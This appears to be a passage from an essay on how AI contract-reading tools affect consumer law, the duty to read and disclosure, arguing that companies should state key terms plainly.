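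Arbel and Becher nevertheless warn that judges and lawmakers might become less vigilant too early. According to a summary of their article on Arbel's website, they oppose prematurely expanding the duty to read and note that consumers currently have little recourse when a smart reader makes a mistake. Under that duty, a customer whose app left out a condition of the refund policy would bear the loss, even though she had done more to learn the terms than almost anyone does now.

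Knowing about a term also doesn't give anyone the power to change it. People who read software licenses were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided, and a tenant who learns that every landlord in town uses the same clause may have to sign anyway. Deliberately burying a term would still be dishonest if machine reading became widespread, but some legal tests might change. The FTC asks what reasonable consumers take from a disclosure, and if most of them relied on AI summaries, it would have to consider what those summaries usually include.

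Senders will have the same AI tools as readers, and it is hard to predict how they will use them. A company can now produce 200 extra warnings in minutes, and its staff may feel less guilty about the length if they assume that machines will read the warnings. But the company can also have a model draft a plain statement of the main terms, then test whether other models and a sample of customers understand it. That makes it harder to claim that a long contract is too complicated to explain briefly.

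The law should encourage the second use, because the sender can prevent mistakes more easily than readers can. Suppose 10,000 customers each use an AI system that has a 94% chance of reporting an important clause. About 600 won't learn of the clause or know that anything is missing. The company already knows about the clause and could state it in one sentence above the button.
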